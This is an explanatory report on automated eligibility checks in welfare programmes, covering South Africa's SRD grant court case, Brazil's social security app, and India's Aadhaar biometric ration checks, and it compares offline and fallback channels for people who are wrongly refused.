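South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to working-age adults with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The amount is less than half the food poverty line, which was 855 rand in August 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

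The government introduced the grant in May 2020, and at first people could apply electronically or by any other available means. The rules then became stricter, according to Twala (2025), the High Court judge who ruled on the grant in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. In August 2021 the government introduced an electronic appeal that did not allow new evidence. In April 2022 it made online applications compulsory and set the income limit at R350 a month. The Black Sash, a civil society organisation, went to court over the limit, and a settlement raised it to R624.

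The regulations that came before the court set out this procedure:

1. The applicant fills in an online form, which asks how they support themselves and how much money they received last month, including gifts.
2. Software looks for the applicant in government databases, including the population register and the records of tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. The software checks the applicant's bank account. If more than R624 came in during the month, it refuses the grant. This check prevails if it conflicts with the databases.
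4. A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal to a tribunal on the same electronic platform, and may not submit anything that the agency did not have at the time of the application.

In the last step, the appeal accepted only evidence included in the online form, which had no place for extra evidence. A woman whose sister had sent her money for a funeral could therefore never show the tribunal what the money was for.

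Between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Neither side disputed these figures, or that stricter eligibility criteria had caused the fall. About 69 per cent of applications succeeded in each month, so the drop in approvals came almost entirely from people who no longer applied, and they had no refusal to appeal against. The online-only rule and the new income limit began in the same month, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how many people each one kept out.

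### The High Court's orders

The Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement that campaigns for social security, challenged the regulations. They gave the court an estimate from SALDRU, a South African research unit, that the checks wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. SALDRU had learned from officials that the unemployment data was more than one to two years old. Many South Africans move in and out of work in that time, so the data would often show a job that had ended. The estimate dates from October 2021 and does not come from a check of individual refusals. Twala recorded it as the applicants' submission and did not adopt it.

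The government replied that the online process was quick and that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or their chief. The National Treasury argued that the checks prevented fraud, and that anyone they wrongly excluded could appeal. But the government conceded that the existing appeal was too narrow and should become a fresh review, which would consider new evidence and decide the case again. The Treasury's defence of the checks therefore relied on a kind of appeal that did not yet exist.

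In January 2025 the judge ruled mostly for the two organisations. The main orders were:

- People must be able to apply at the social security agency's offices as well as online.
- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive.
- The rules that provide for the database and bank checks are invalid.
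- The rule that bars new evidence in an appeal is invalid.
- The income limit and the amount of the grant are invalid, and the government must plan to raise both.

Under these definitions, the sister's gift would not count against the woman. The judge sided with the state on one point, ruling that the agency could ask applicants about gifts as long as it did not treat them as income.

None of the orders changed the rule that people must lodge appeals on the electronic platform. If the orders take effect as they stand, someone without a phone will be able to apply at a counter and rely on new evidence in an appeal, but will still have to file that appeal online or find somebody else to do it.

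The judge gave the government leave to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness", allAfrica reported. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends such orders.

### The appeal hearing of August 2026

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Both sides relied on large numbers, and only some of the figures in the case are settled.

| Figure or statement | Status |
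|---|---|
| Applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million in 2022 | Undisputed in the High Court |
| The government databases are unreliable | Both sides accepted this in the High Court |
| 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants go unpaid each month | Both sides accepted this in the High Court |
| The checks wrongly reject 35 per cent of eligible people | The applicants' claim, based on the 2021 estimate |
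| The databases wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants | A claim by the applicants' lawyer at the appeal |
| People file a million appeals a month, and 99 per cent fail | A claim by the applicants' lawyer at the appeal |
| Expanding the grant would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year | A claim by the Treasury's lawyer at the appeal |

The applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, took the 33 per cent from "some of the sources" and presented it as an upper limit. Other figures from the hearing were about 15 million people on the system and 8.5 million recipients. If the software wrongly excluded a third of all 15 million, that would be about 5 million people, or roughly three-quarters of those it refused. If it wrongly excluded a third of eligible people, as in the older estimate, the total would be about 4.2 million. An audit of a random sample of refusals could show whether either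 number is roughly right.

Brickhill called the 99 per cent a "massive red flag", according to Roberts. The figure is good evidence that appeals rarely change anything, but weaker evidence about how many refusals are wrongful, because the tribunal rereads the same databases and cannot consider new documents. The agency also decides on the grant month by month, so the 12 million appeals may include several from the same person in one year. The figure is still discouraging for a refused applicant, because at a 1 per cent chance of success, an appeal over one month's grant is worth R3.70 on average, which would hardly pay for a trip to somebody with a smartphone.

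Herman van Eeden, who represented the social development department and the agency, answered that refused applicants are told the reason and can have the database corrected. According to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, he acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people. To get a correction, applicants must find out which office holds the wrong record and persuade it to change the record. The High Court judge had already called it "absurd" to expect applicants to update the government's databases.

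The state said people could get help through self-help kiosks at the agency's offices, email, call centres and community outreach. Brickhill replied that the agency had only piloted the kiosks at some offices, and that people could not walk into any office and ask for help. One of the judges, Pieter Meyer, asked why staff could not assist people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The Global Center on AI Governance, a friend of the court, argued that equal access to the grant requires online or in-person access, and that people refused by software should receive individual reasons they can understand.

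### Would counters cause "administrative paralysis"?

Van Eeden warned that replacing the automated process with one that needs human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis", because the system handles 15 million people. Brickhill answered that the online system could stay. The order would only give new applicants who cannot use it the option of applying in person.

Suppose 5 per cent of the 15 million needed to visit a counter once a year, for 20 minutes each. That would be 750,000 visits and 250,000 hours, or about 156 clerks who each spend 1,600 hours a year serving the public. If 20 per cent needed to visit, the agency would need 625 clerks. Both percentages are guesses, and the clerks would also need offices and training, but neither number of clerks seems large enough to paralyse a programme of this size.

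Reviewing the evidence in appeals would take far more work. A million appeals a month at 15 minutes each would occupy nearly 1,900 full-time reviewers. The warning therefore applies more to reviewing every appeal afresh than to providing a counter, although better first decisions would reduce the number of appeals.

The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, made a separate argument about cost. allAfrica reports his estimate as R93 billion to R139 billion a year, while Roberts gives an upper figure of R109 billion. The estimate depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit, so it doesn't measure the cost of opening counters or admitting new evidence.

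If easier access brought in more recipients, each would cost R4,440 a year. Paying the 4.5 million people in the 2021 estimate would cost about R20 billion a year, compared with a budget of R33.6 billion for the whole grant in 2024/25. The Treasury has good reason to worry about this, but if the estimate is right, the existing rules already entitle these people to the money. Brickhill argued that a government that has to limit the number of recipients should openly change who qualifies instead of making it hard to apply.

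The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to Damons. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it completes a permanent replacement.

### Brazil's social security app

Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker in north-eastern Brazil, cannot read. Her daughter filed her pension claim through Meu INSS, the app of the national social security institute (INSS). The software immediately refused the claim because it identified de Brito as a man. Rural women in Brazil can retire at 55, de Brito's age, but rural men have to wait until 60.

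According to Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), people also had to appeal through the app and waited 278 days on average for an answer. De Brito was approved the month after she applied, but only because her case reached the directors of INSS through a contact at a confederation of agricultural workers. The directors corrected the mistake.

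INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), an internal audit, describes two tools that the app uses. One uses machine learning to group pending claims and find those that software can decide. The other decides those claims automatically, using predefined rules. In the first half of 2025, the software decided 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit and refused 52 per cent of them (280,231).

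The auditors examined 261 of these refusals. In 110 of them, the applicant's answers on the form conflicted with the attached documents or the government's records. The auditors blamed much of this on the way the form asked for information and recommended plainer language. They also found that the software refused some claims from small farmers and similar workers when the rules required it to pass those claims to staff.

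One badly worded question can cause thousands of refusals. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) describes a maternity pay form that asked women whether they had taken leave from work. Women could misread this as asking whether they had left their job for good, and the software refused everyone who answered "no". Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, of which 51,883 were automatic. A clerk could have asked a mother of a newborn what she meant by "no".

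Few people challenged these decisions. In 2022 people appealed against 6.8 per cent of all refusals. For automatic refusals the rate was at most 6.3 per cent (50,464 appeals against more than 800,000 refusals). Nicolás and Sampaio add that people often did not receive the record that INSS had relied on, so they had little basis for an appeal.

The software did not clearly make more mistakes than staff, however. Brazil's federal audit court found faults in 10.94 per cent of the automatic refusals from January to May 2024, and in 13.20 per cent of the manual refusals from 2023, according to Correio da Manhã (2025). Staff handle the more complicated claims, so the comparison may make the software look more accurate than it is. Automatic refusals of rural workers have also become less common. Rest of World reports that INSS refused about 34,300 rural claims in January 2025, compared with 53,400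 a year earlier. Still, if one in nine of the 280,231 automatic refusals over six months of 2025 was wrongful, about 31,000 people needed a correction.

### The offices behind the app

A rule cited in an internal audit of INSS offices (INSS, 2025) lets people without access to remote channels file a claim at a counter, by appointment. Nicolás and Sampaio, however, write that people can claim benefits only through the app or the website. The rule is less clear about appeals. It lists first appeals as an office service only when a company files them, so an individual would have to rely on the general exception for people who cannot get online.

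INSS's 1,587 offices handled more than 22 million visits in 2024, which suggests that a large benefits agency can run both an app and counters. About 4.6 million of those visits, a fifth of the total, were for help with getting online, because people needed a password to their government account. In August 2025 INSS began to separately record visits in which staff help people use the app, the website or the phone line, and it counted 45,506 of them in September and October.

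The auditors found that services varied from office to office and that the public lacked clear information about them. De Brito at first welcomed the app because her nearest office was four hours away by bus. But she cannot read the app, so she depends on her daughter whether she uses it or travels to the office.

### What happens when an office closes

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li measured the effect of closing US Social Security Administration field offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. To separate this effect from other trends, they compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later.

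After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10 per cent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent. The decline lasted and was largest among people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions.

Suppose that 1,000 people in an area apply and 500 succeed, and that after the closure 900 apply and 420 succeed. Applications have fallen by 10% and awards by 16%. If the closure had mainly discouraged people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications. Instead, it either discouraged people who were likely to qualify or left those who still applied with worse applications because nobody had helped them.

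Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys. Closing an office without adding staff at the next one therefore also harms people who never used the closed office. The study covers first applications for disability benefits, which require more medical paperwork than most grants. Closures could discourage appeals at least as much, because an appeal also involves forms and evidence, and the person has already been refused once.

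### Laws that guarantee an offline alternative

Some countries require public bodies to provide another channel for people who cannot use the internet, but the strength of the guarantee varies. Brazil's 2021 digital government law includes a guideline to keep in-person service available "according to the characteristics, relevance and target public of the service". This wording lets an agency decide how much in-person service its public needs.

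In a 2022 case about residence permits, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, held that the government could make online applications compulsory only if it helped people who had difficulty with them and offered another way to apply if that help was not enough. A 2024 Brussels ordinance specifies the alternatives: a physical reception point, a telephone service and contact by post. In the Netherlands, a law in force since January 2026 gives people the right to deal with public authorities electronically without generally requiring them to do so, and it requires authorities to offer suitable support.

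A guarantee of contact by post does little for people who cannot write. A right to "support" is ambiguous, because an agency could satisfy it with a video on its website. The most useful rule for a person with low literacy would name the channels and state that each accepts appeals. The South African order comes close to this for applications by adding "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation. The order does not do the same for appeals, but a similar phrase in the regulation on appeals would.

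### Comparing counters, kiosks, phone lines and outreach

Offline channels suit different people, though agencies often offer several together as if any of them could replace the website. The table shows who can use each one without a helper.

| Channel | Who can use it unaided | Who still needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed counter | People who cannot read or have no phone, if they can travel there | People who live far away, cannot leave home or work during office hours |
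| Self-help kiosk | People who read well but lack a device or a connection | People who cannot read or use a touchscreen, and those who cannot travel |
| Free phone line with staff | People who cannot read or travel, if they have or can borrow a phone | People without any phone, many deaf people, and those who speak a language the staff do not |
| Outreach visit | People nearby who cannot read, travel or use a phone | People who do not hear about the visit or are away that day |

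Of these channels, the kiosk helps the fewest people with low literacy. It provides a screen and a connection, which helps someone who has run out of data but not someone who cannot read the form. A kiosk with spoken instructions would do better, and one with a clerk beside it would work almost as well as a counter. The state's reliance on kiosks in the South African case therefore addresses judges' questions about people without phones better than their questions about people without digital skills.

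A phone line reaches the most people for the least money, but agencies often limit what it can do. Nicolás and Sampaio report that callers to INSS's free number could speak to a person and learn how to claim, but still had to make the claim online. Phone lines can also accept challenges, as the Madhya Pradesh helpline does by taking spoken complaints, although callers still need another way to hand over documents.

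Outreach can help people whom no other channel reaches, but visits may be too infrequent for appeal deadlines. If a van visits a village every three months and people have 30 days to appeal, most people's deadlines will pass before the van returns. Even South Africa's 90-day deadline would only just cover the gap between visits.

An agency can combine the channels so that each covers the others' weaknesses. A refused applicant could call to register an objection, which would stop the deadline from running, and bring the documents later to a counter or an outreach visit. The operator would give her a case number over the phone and post her a paper copy. She would need only one journey, and would no longer lose the appeal because of a late bus or a queue at the office.

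## Refusal by a fingerprint or face scanner

A woman whose fingerprint fails at a ration shop often lacks the letter or case number that usually identifies the decision when people object to a refusal at an office or by phone. Nobody has decided in writing that she isn't entitled to grain, so it is unclear what she would appeal against.

In India, she could complain about at least three things:

- The scanner rejected the right person. This concerns the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the Aadhaar database.
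- The shopkeeper did not use a fallback procedure. This concerns the state food department, which supervises the shop.
- She did not receive her grain for the month. This also concerns the food department, whatever the reason for the failure.

The complaint about the missing grain is the easiest to support, because she does not have to know why the scan failed. Her name is on the ration list, and the shop's electronic records show that nobody collected her share. UIDAI keeps no information about the purpose of an identity check, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details* (2026), so it could not confirm that she was trying to buy food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports that people rarely use the complaint procedures for rations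 and generally think they don't work.

### What happens at the counter

Muralidharan and colleagues describe the procedure that Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, introduced in 2016:

1. The shopkeeper types the ration card number into a small device.
2. The device lists the family members who have an Aadhaar number linked to the card, and the shopkeeper selects the one who has come. Someone who is not on this list cannot continue.
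3. The person places a finger on the reader, and the device sends the scan to the Aadhaar database for comparison.
4. After three failed attempts, the person can ask for a one-time code by text message.
5. If the fingerprint or the code is accepted, the device shows how much grain is due. The shopkeeper enters the amount sold, and the device prints a receipt and reads the details aloud in Hindi.

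The system combines a biometric comparison with a fixed rule that nobody gets grain without a match or a code. About 15 per cent of shops had no connection, so their devices stored the fingerprint without checking it.

The receipt comes only after a sale, so a customer whose scan fails leaves with no written record. Even after a sale, people often reported getting no receipt, and shopkeepers could turn the sound down. Customers could collect missed grain the following month, but after that the claim lapsed. Someone whose scans failed in both January and February therefore lost January's grain.

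India's official rules on fallback procedures are generous. In 2017, an 11-year-old girl died in Jharkhand, allegedly after her family was denied rations because their card was not linked to Aadhaar. UIDAI then told the states not to refuse benefits for lack of an Aadhaar number, according to Factly's *While UIDAI requests States not to deny benefits to those without Aadhaar*. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025) confirms that organisations must by law serve people who cannot complete the Aadhaar check and tell them about other ways to prove their identity. Northeast Herald's *Over 99% ration cards seeded with Aadhar to target genuine PDS beneficiaries* reports a similar instruction for free grain that also covers network failures.

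In practice, the state and the shopkeeper control the fallback. The state decides what its devices allow, and Jharkhand's had no manual override. The shopkeeper decides whether to try another finger, mention the code or send the customer away. Shopkeepers also have a reason not to make exceptions. In the north-eastern state of Nagaland, a shop's next delivery depends on how much grain it reports distributing with biometric checks, according to Ngullie (2025) in *Biometric Governance and Human Rights*. A shopkeeper who accepts a signature instead may receive less grain the next month.

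People who fail a scan can now lose more than a month's food. The central government requires every person named on a ration card, including those who never go to the shop, to pass a biometric check. By March 2025 about 76 per cent had done so, according to IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion*, an article by a food rights researcher and a public health researcher. Odisha state suspended rice for more than 2 million people who had not completed the check. Migrant workers may take the check at any ration shop in the country, but a shopkeeper in Mumbai sent a painter back to his village in Jharkhand for it. A construction worker in Tripura passed the check, but the result never appeared in her state's records.

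### Why three attempts may not help

Suppose that one million people come for grain and each scan has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, the chance of failing three times is

0.05³ = 0.000125,

so the scanner refuses 125 people. This looks like a very safe system.

But a worn fingerprint is still worn at the second attempt. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of people fail 80 per cent of the time. To keep the average at 5 per cent, everyone else must fail at a rate *g* that satisfies

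0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × *g* = 0.05,

which gives *g* ≈ 0.0347. The number of people who fail all three attempts is then

20,000 × 0.8³ + 980,000 × 0.0347³ ≈ 10,240 + 41 ≈ 10,280.

That is about eighty times as many, although the average failure rate is 5 per cent in both cases. Extra attempts also help much less.

| Attempts allowed | Refused if every attempt is independent | Refused if 2% of people fail 80% of the time |
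|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | about 13,980 |
| 3 | 125 | about 10,280 |
| 6 | fewer than 1 | about 5,240 |

Being able to send someone else from the household helps more than a fourth attempt. A bricklayer in the 2 per cent may be able to send his wife, but a widow with worn fingers who lives alone has no one who can go for her. If the wife's fingers scan normally, the chance that both she and her husband fail three times is about 1 in 47,000, assuming that her Aadhaar number is linked to the card and that she can get to the shop.

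*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) covers fingerprint checks on 3.77 million ration cards in the southern Indian state during the first half of December 2017. The check failed for 94,030 cards, or 2.5 per cent, and the rate exceeded 5 per cent in two districts. In 92 per cent of the failures, the fingerprint did not match the stored record.

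Of these cards, 5,264 had also failed in November. If the failure rate was similar in both months and the failures were independent, only about 2,350 cards would have failed twice, so some households had a lasting problem. But the cards that failed twice made up under 6 per cent of December's failures. In the invented example, about half of the people refused one month would be refused again the next. The real failures seem to have been less concentrated, perhaps because families sent someone else the second time. Households that gave up after November would also be missing from December's failures.

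The error messages did not show whether a mismatch came from a dirty scanner, a badly placed finger or a poor image. Singh and Chhatre recommend clearer messages and a test that identifies each person's best finger. The test could help people like the Nagaland farm worker in her nineties whom Ngullie interviewed. The reader detects her right finger but not her left.

### The Jharkhand experiment

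Jharkhand's government let Muralidharan and colleagues randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the scanners. The first 87 served as the treatment group and the other 45 as a comparison group. The researchers surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries several times and compared what the beneficiaries received with what the government had sent to the shops.

On average, the fingerprint check did not change the value of what people received or the amount of the government's supply that never reached beneficiaries (leakage). But the probability that a beneficiary received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, or nearly 300,000 people, although the statistical evidence for this estimate is fairly weak. Collecting rations also cost people 17 per cent more, partly because they made twice as many wasted trips.

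The harm was concentrated among the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card when the study began. These households tended to be poorer and less educated, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, an increase of half. Most of these people were probably turned away before a scan could falsely reject them, because the device did not list them. They would have benefited from a manual override but not from a better scanner.

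A larger loss followed in July 2017, when the state began to use the devices' records to decide how much grain to send. It subtracted the grain that each shop should have had left over since receiving its device. Some shopkeepers no longer had that grain and passed part of the shortage on to their customers. Between 1.2 and 1.7 million people lost their rations at some point because of this change. Even people who passed the fingerprint check could receive no grain. Strong protests led the state to pause the policy after four months, but it brought the policy back the following year.

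The same researchers had found much better results in Andhra Pradesh, where leakage fell and beneficiaries were no worse off after the state introduced biometric cards for welfare payments. Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years and let staff pay people whose biometric check failed, while Jharkhand installed its scanners within six months without a manual override. The programmes differed in other ways too, since Andhra Pradesh's paid money and Jharkhand's sold grain, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the override. The Andhra Pradesh results do show that a biometric system can reduce leakage without turning away everyone who fails the check.

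### The government's case on leakage

The government has a strong reason to check identities, because shopkeepers can sell subsidised grain on the open market for several times its official price. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera, prominent critics of compulsory Aadhaar checks, estimated that 42 per cent of the grain did not reach the people it was meant for in 2011–12. A shopkeeper who needs a customer's fingerprint for each sale cannot easily claim to have served people who do not exist.

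Officials point to the number of cards they have removed. A parliamentary committee counted 68 million removals between 2013 and 2025 and concluded that they improved the targeting of the subsidy, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). The news outlet ETV Bharat reports that states deleted 4.14 million "fake" cards in 2025.

The number of deleted cards does not show how many were fake. When officials in Telangana re-checked some of the cards the state had cancelled, they approved thousands of the families. In the Jharkhand experiment, about 15 per cent of beneficiaries in the comparison areas received nothing in a given month. Most were real people who could not get their grain, and at most 3 per cent of them were invented.

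A fingerprint also proves who came to the shop but not how much food they took home. Muralidharan and colleagues found that people had confirmed by fingerprint that they received more food than they actually did. Leakage fell only when the state used the records to cut supplies. In the areas that had used the scanners longest, the value of the grain sent to shops fell by 37 per cent. About two-thirds of that drop came from reduced leakage, and the other third came from beneficiaries receiving less.

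They estimate that the state could have avoided the loss to beneficiaries by not counting the missing stock from earlier months, and that leakage would still have fallen by about 13 per cent of the value sent out. The government could therefore reduce leakage without refusing people who fail a scan.

### Why the estimates of exclusion differ

In 2017, Drèze, Khera and colleagues surveyed about 900 households in rural Jharkhand. They compared villages where the online fingerprint check was compulsory with villages that did not depend on it. About a fifth of households in the villages with compulsory checks got no grain in the month the survey covered, roughly five times the share in the other villages. Their article described the result as hardship without benefit.

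Ngullie interviewed 50 people in and around Kohima, the capital of Nagaland, in January 2024. They were people aged 80 and over, widows, disabled people, manual labourers and migrants. One shopkeeper said 50 to 60 of the shop's 351 beneficiaries had trouble with the fingerprint reader. The state food department estimated more than 100,000 people were excluded because they had not enrolled in Aadhaar.

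These numbers measure different things.

| Evidence | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh records, Singh and Chhatre | 2.5% | Cards that failed the check, whether or not the family got grain later |
| Jharkhand experiment, Muralidharan and colleagues | 2.4 percentage points | The increase in people who received nothing in a month, including those with no linked number |
| Jharkhand survey, Drèze, Khera and colleagues | about 20% | Households without grain for any reason, in villages with a compulsory online check |
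| One shop in Nagaland, Ngullie | 14% to 17% | People who had difficulty with the reader, even if it worked in the end |

The experiment gives the best estimate of what the scanners caused, because the areas that received them first were chosen at random. The village survey found a much larger difference, but the two groups of villages may have differed in other ways, such as how reliable their shops were. The village survey also took place in 2017, when shops had used the devices for longer. Another survey, by Ronald Abraham and colleagues in 2018, found that far more people missed their rations for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar than because of it.

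How many households go without grain after a failed scan depends on how often the fallback works. IDR cites a finding from the *State of Aadhaar* report of 2020 that more than 30 per cent of people whose check failed at a ration shop got no grain. If this had been true in Andhra Pradesh in December 2017, households holding about 28,000 of the 94,030 cards would have gone without, or 0.75 per cent of all cards. The same share of India's 205 million ration cards is about 1.5 million households. This is only a rough guide, because the 30 per cent figure and the Andhra Pradesh figures come from different places and years.

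### Codes sent to a phone

A one-time code is the usual fallback where the network works. In Kushinagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, shops offer it to older people when both the fingerprint and the iris scan fail, according to Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper. The code goes to the phone number registered with Aadhaar, so people who never registered a number or have lost the phone cannot use it.

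Researchers from LibTech India reported in Scroll, an Indian news site, that Jharkhand had begun to require a code sent to the registered phone number from anyone who wanted to change a ration card, for example to add a child. Changing a card is separate from collecting grain, but both rely on the same phone number. One in ten households in Jharkhand had no mobile phone. The law treats the eldest woman as the head of the household for rations, yet the registered number often belonged to a male relative or had stopped working because the family could not afford to keep it active. In one village, people reported paying intermediaries between 500 and 1,600 rupees for services such as linking a number, which should be free or nearly free.

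People with the faintest fingerprints are often old, and old people are less likely to have a phone, so the average rate of phone ownership can make this fallback look better than it is. In the earlier example, 10,280 people failed three scans. If 10 per cent of them had no working registered number, 1,028 would go without grain. If half had none, 5,140 would. A state should test the fallback on people whom the first check rejects, not on the general population.

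### Iris scans and face recognition

Iris scans avoid the problem of worn fingerprints. In 2026 one district's food department added them at all 471 of its ration shops to help older people and labourers. People who had lenses put in their eyes after enrolling, probably in cataract operations, must first update their Aadhaar record, according to Punjabi Jagran (2026), a Punjabi-language newspaper. An older person who has not done this may therefore fail the iris scan.

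UIDAI also launched face recognition for ration distribution in autumn 2026, according to Patrika (2026), another Hindi newspaper. An Indian nutrition programme for young children, pregnant women and new mothers was already using it. Since July 2025, staff at village childcare centres have had to match a beneficiary's face and use a one-time code before they hand out food to take home.

By June 2026 the programme had verified 97.87 per cent of its 43.7 million eligible beneficiaries, leaving 932,322 unverified, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The rate was 99.94 per cent in Karnataka, 90.91 per cent in neighbouring Kerala and 74.99 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh. Faces do not differ enough between states to explain these gaps, which probably reflect network coverage, staffing and how soon each state began. Those left unverified may include many people whom nobody had yet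 tried to scan, so their share is not a false rejection rate.

Two members of parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry answered with the percentage of people verified. It also described its safeguards, including offline face matching, a helpline in 17 languages and the option for women and adolescent girls to nominate someone to collect the food. It gave no figure for how often people used these safeguards.

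Other official answers leave the same gap. In August 2025 a member of parliament asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology whether any survey had measured how many entitled people lost benefits because of failed biometric checks. The ministry listed alternative methods but cited no survey. According to ETV Bharat, shops distribute 98.75 per cent of ration grain with digital checks. This figure covers only grain that people received, so it does not reflect those who left with none. The parliamentary committee's July 2026 report gives no rate either, but the committee found that fingerprint checks keep failing for older people and manual labourers, and called for alternative ways to check identity.

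Biometric checks are spreading in India. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to authenticate this way to buy subsidised cooking gas (Burt, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, 2026).

### The Supreme Court on digital identity checks

In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), the Supreme Court of India ordered human review of some failed identity checks. The petitioners were survivors of acid attacks and a blind man. Banks and phone companies must verify their customers' identity, and many do so through an app. Some apps ask customers to blink to show that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Survivors with damaged eyes could not blink, so they could not open a bank account or buy a SIM card.

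The two judges issued 20 directions. Several are relevant to people who fail a biometric check or have low literacy:

- The central bank must issue guidelines on ways other than blinking to show that a customer is present.
- The authorities must establish human review for cases in which accessibility problems prevent verification. A designated officer "shall be empowered to override automated rejections" case by case.
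- Paper-based identity checks must continue as an alternative for the petitioners and people in similar situations.
- Companies should accept the image of a thumbprint, which helps people who cannot sign.
- The authorities must set up a complaints procedure and helplines for disabled people, and publish information in easy-to-read and spoken forms.

The ruling does not directly help a bricklayer whose worn fingerprints are rejected at a ration shop. It concerns digital identity checks for disabled people, and worn fingerprints alone do not make someone disabled in law. He could rely on the judges' reasoning, which is broader than their orders. They wrote that the digital divide also excludes rural, older and poorer people, and that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. A later court could use that reasoning to require alternative identity checks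 for food rations too.

The officer reviews rejected applications, and a bank has a record of each one. A ration shop would have to start recording its refusals before anyone could review them.

### A comparison with Uganda

Uganda pays a small monthly grant to older people, from the age of 80 in most of the country. Recipients must have a national identity card. In 2021 a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan organisations published *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a report on people whom this requirement had excluded. Some had no card, and others had a card with the wrong date of birth, which made them appear too young for the grant.

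A wrong birth date is easier to contest than a failed scan, because a relative can read the date on the card and someone who remembers the birth can contradict it. But the office that pays the grant does not control the identity record, so an old person may have to go to a second office to correct it. India similarly divides responsibility between UIDAI and the food departments. Ngullie found that neither shopkeepers nor state officials could resolve biometric failures, and that enrolment agencies had to leave the final decision to UIDAI's automated checks.

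The two countries therefore need different fallbacks. A manual override of the fingerprint reader would not help a Ugandan whose card shows the wrong age. She needs an official who can accept other evidence of her age, such as a baptism record or a statement from a village leader.

### Which fallback works best

With a manual override, the shopkeeper checks the ration card, hands over the grain and records that the scan failed. The override needs no phone, connection or second visit, so it helps more people than any other fallback. But dishonest shopkeepers could record overrides for customers who never came, then sell their grain.

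Spot checks would control false overrides better than a limit on their number. A limit of 5 per cent would allow only 17 overrides in the Nagaland shop with 351 beneficiaries, where 50 to 60 have trouble with the reader. If the shop recorded 55 overrides in a month and 20 were false, an inspector who visited five of the 55 people at random would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The device should offer the override automatically after the third failed scan. The state should count grain given out this way as properly distributed when it calculates the shop's next delivery, because otherwise the shopkeeper still has a reason to refuse.

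The record of an override should not require a signature. Some people Ngullie interviewed preferred the fingerprint reader because they could not write. One widow said she shivered when she held a pen. An inked thumbprint in a register would suit her, since it marks receipt and no software has to match it.

A nominated proxy is someone who collects the food on another person's behalf. This is the best option for people who are bedridden, because an override at the counter cannot help them. In August 2026 the central government allowed proxies for farmers in Madhya Pradesh who could not sell their crops under a support scheme because their fingerprints failed. The farmer still had to attend, and could name a proxy only after every permitted attempt had failed, according to IANS's *Centre relaxes PSS procurement norms for MP farmers facing Aadhaar biometric failures* (2026). A proxy scheme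 with these conditions is useless to someone who cannot leave home. The nutrition programme's version is better because a woman who cannot come may send someone else. However, a proxy may keep some of the food, and a person who lives alone may have nobody to trust except the shopkeeper. People should be able to change their proxy by telling an official, without filling in a form.

An offline card carries a photograph and a printed code that a device can read without contacting the database, so it works during a network failure. UIDAI already offers such codes. The holder does not have to read anything, but must still have the card, and the shopkeeper must accept it. Before the scanners arrived in Jharkhand, some shopkeepers reportedly kept their customers' ration cards. An offline card is a good backup when the connection is bad or fingerprints are worn, but it gives little protection against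 a dishonest shopkeeper.

A printed failure receipt gives the customer a record she can use to contest the refusal, though it doesn't get her the grain. It should show the date, the card number, the check that failed, the amount of grain due and a free phone number. A customer who cannot read it can hand it to a helper, or read out the digits if she knows them. Jharkhand's devices already have printers, so the extra cost would be small. The device would have to print the receipt automatically, because shopkeepers often fail to hand over receipts even for completed sales.

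The best version would also report each failed scan to the food department. The department's software could then list every card with a failed scan and no later sale that month, much as Singh and Chhatre identified individual cards in Andhra Pradesh's records. An official could call or visit those households before their claim to the grain lapsed, without waiting for a complaint.

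## Helpers, advocates and gatekeepers

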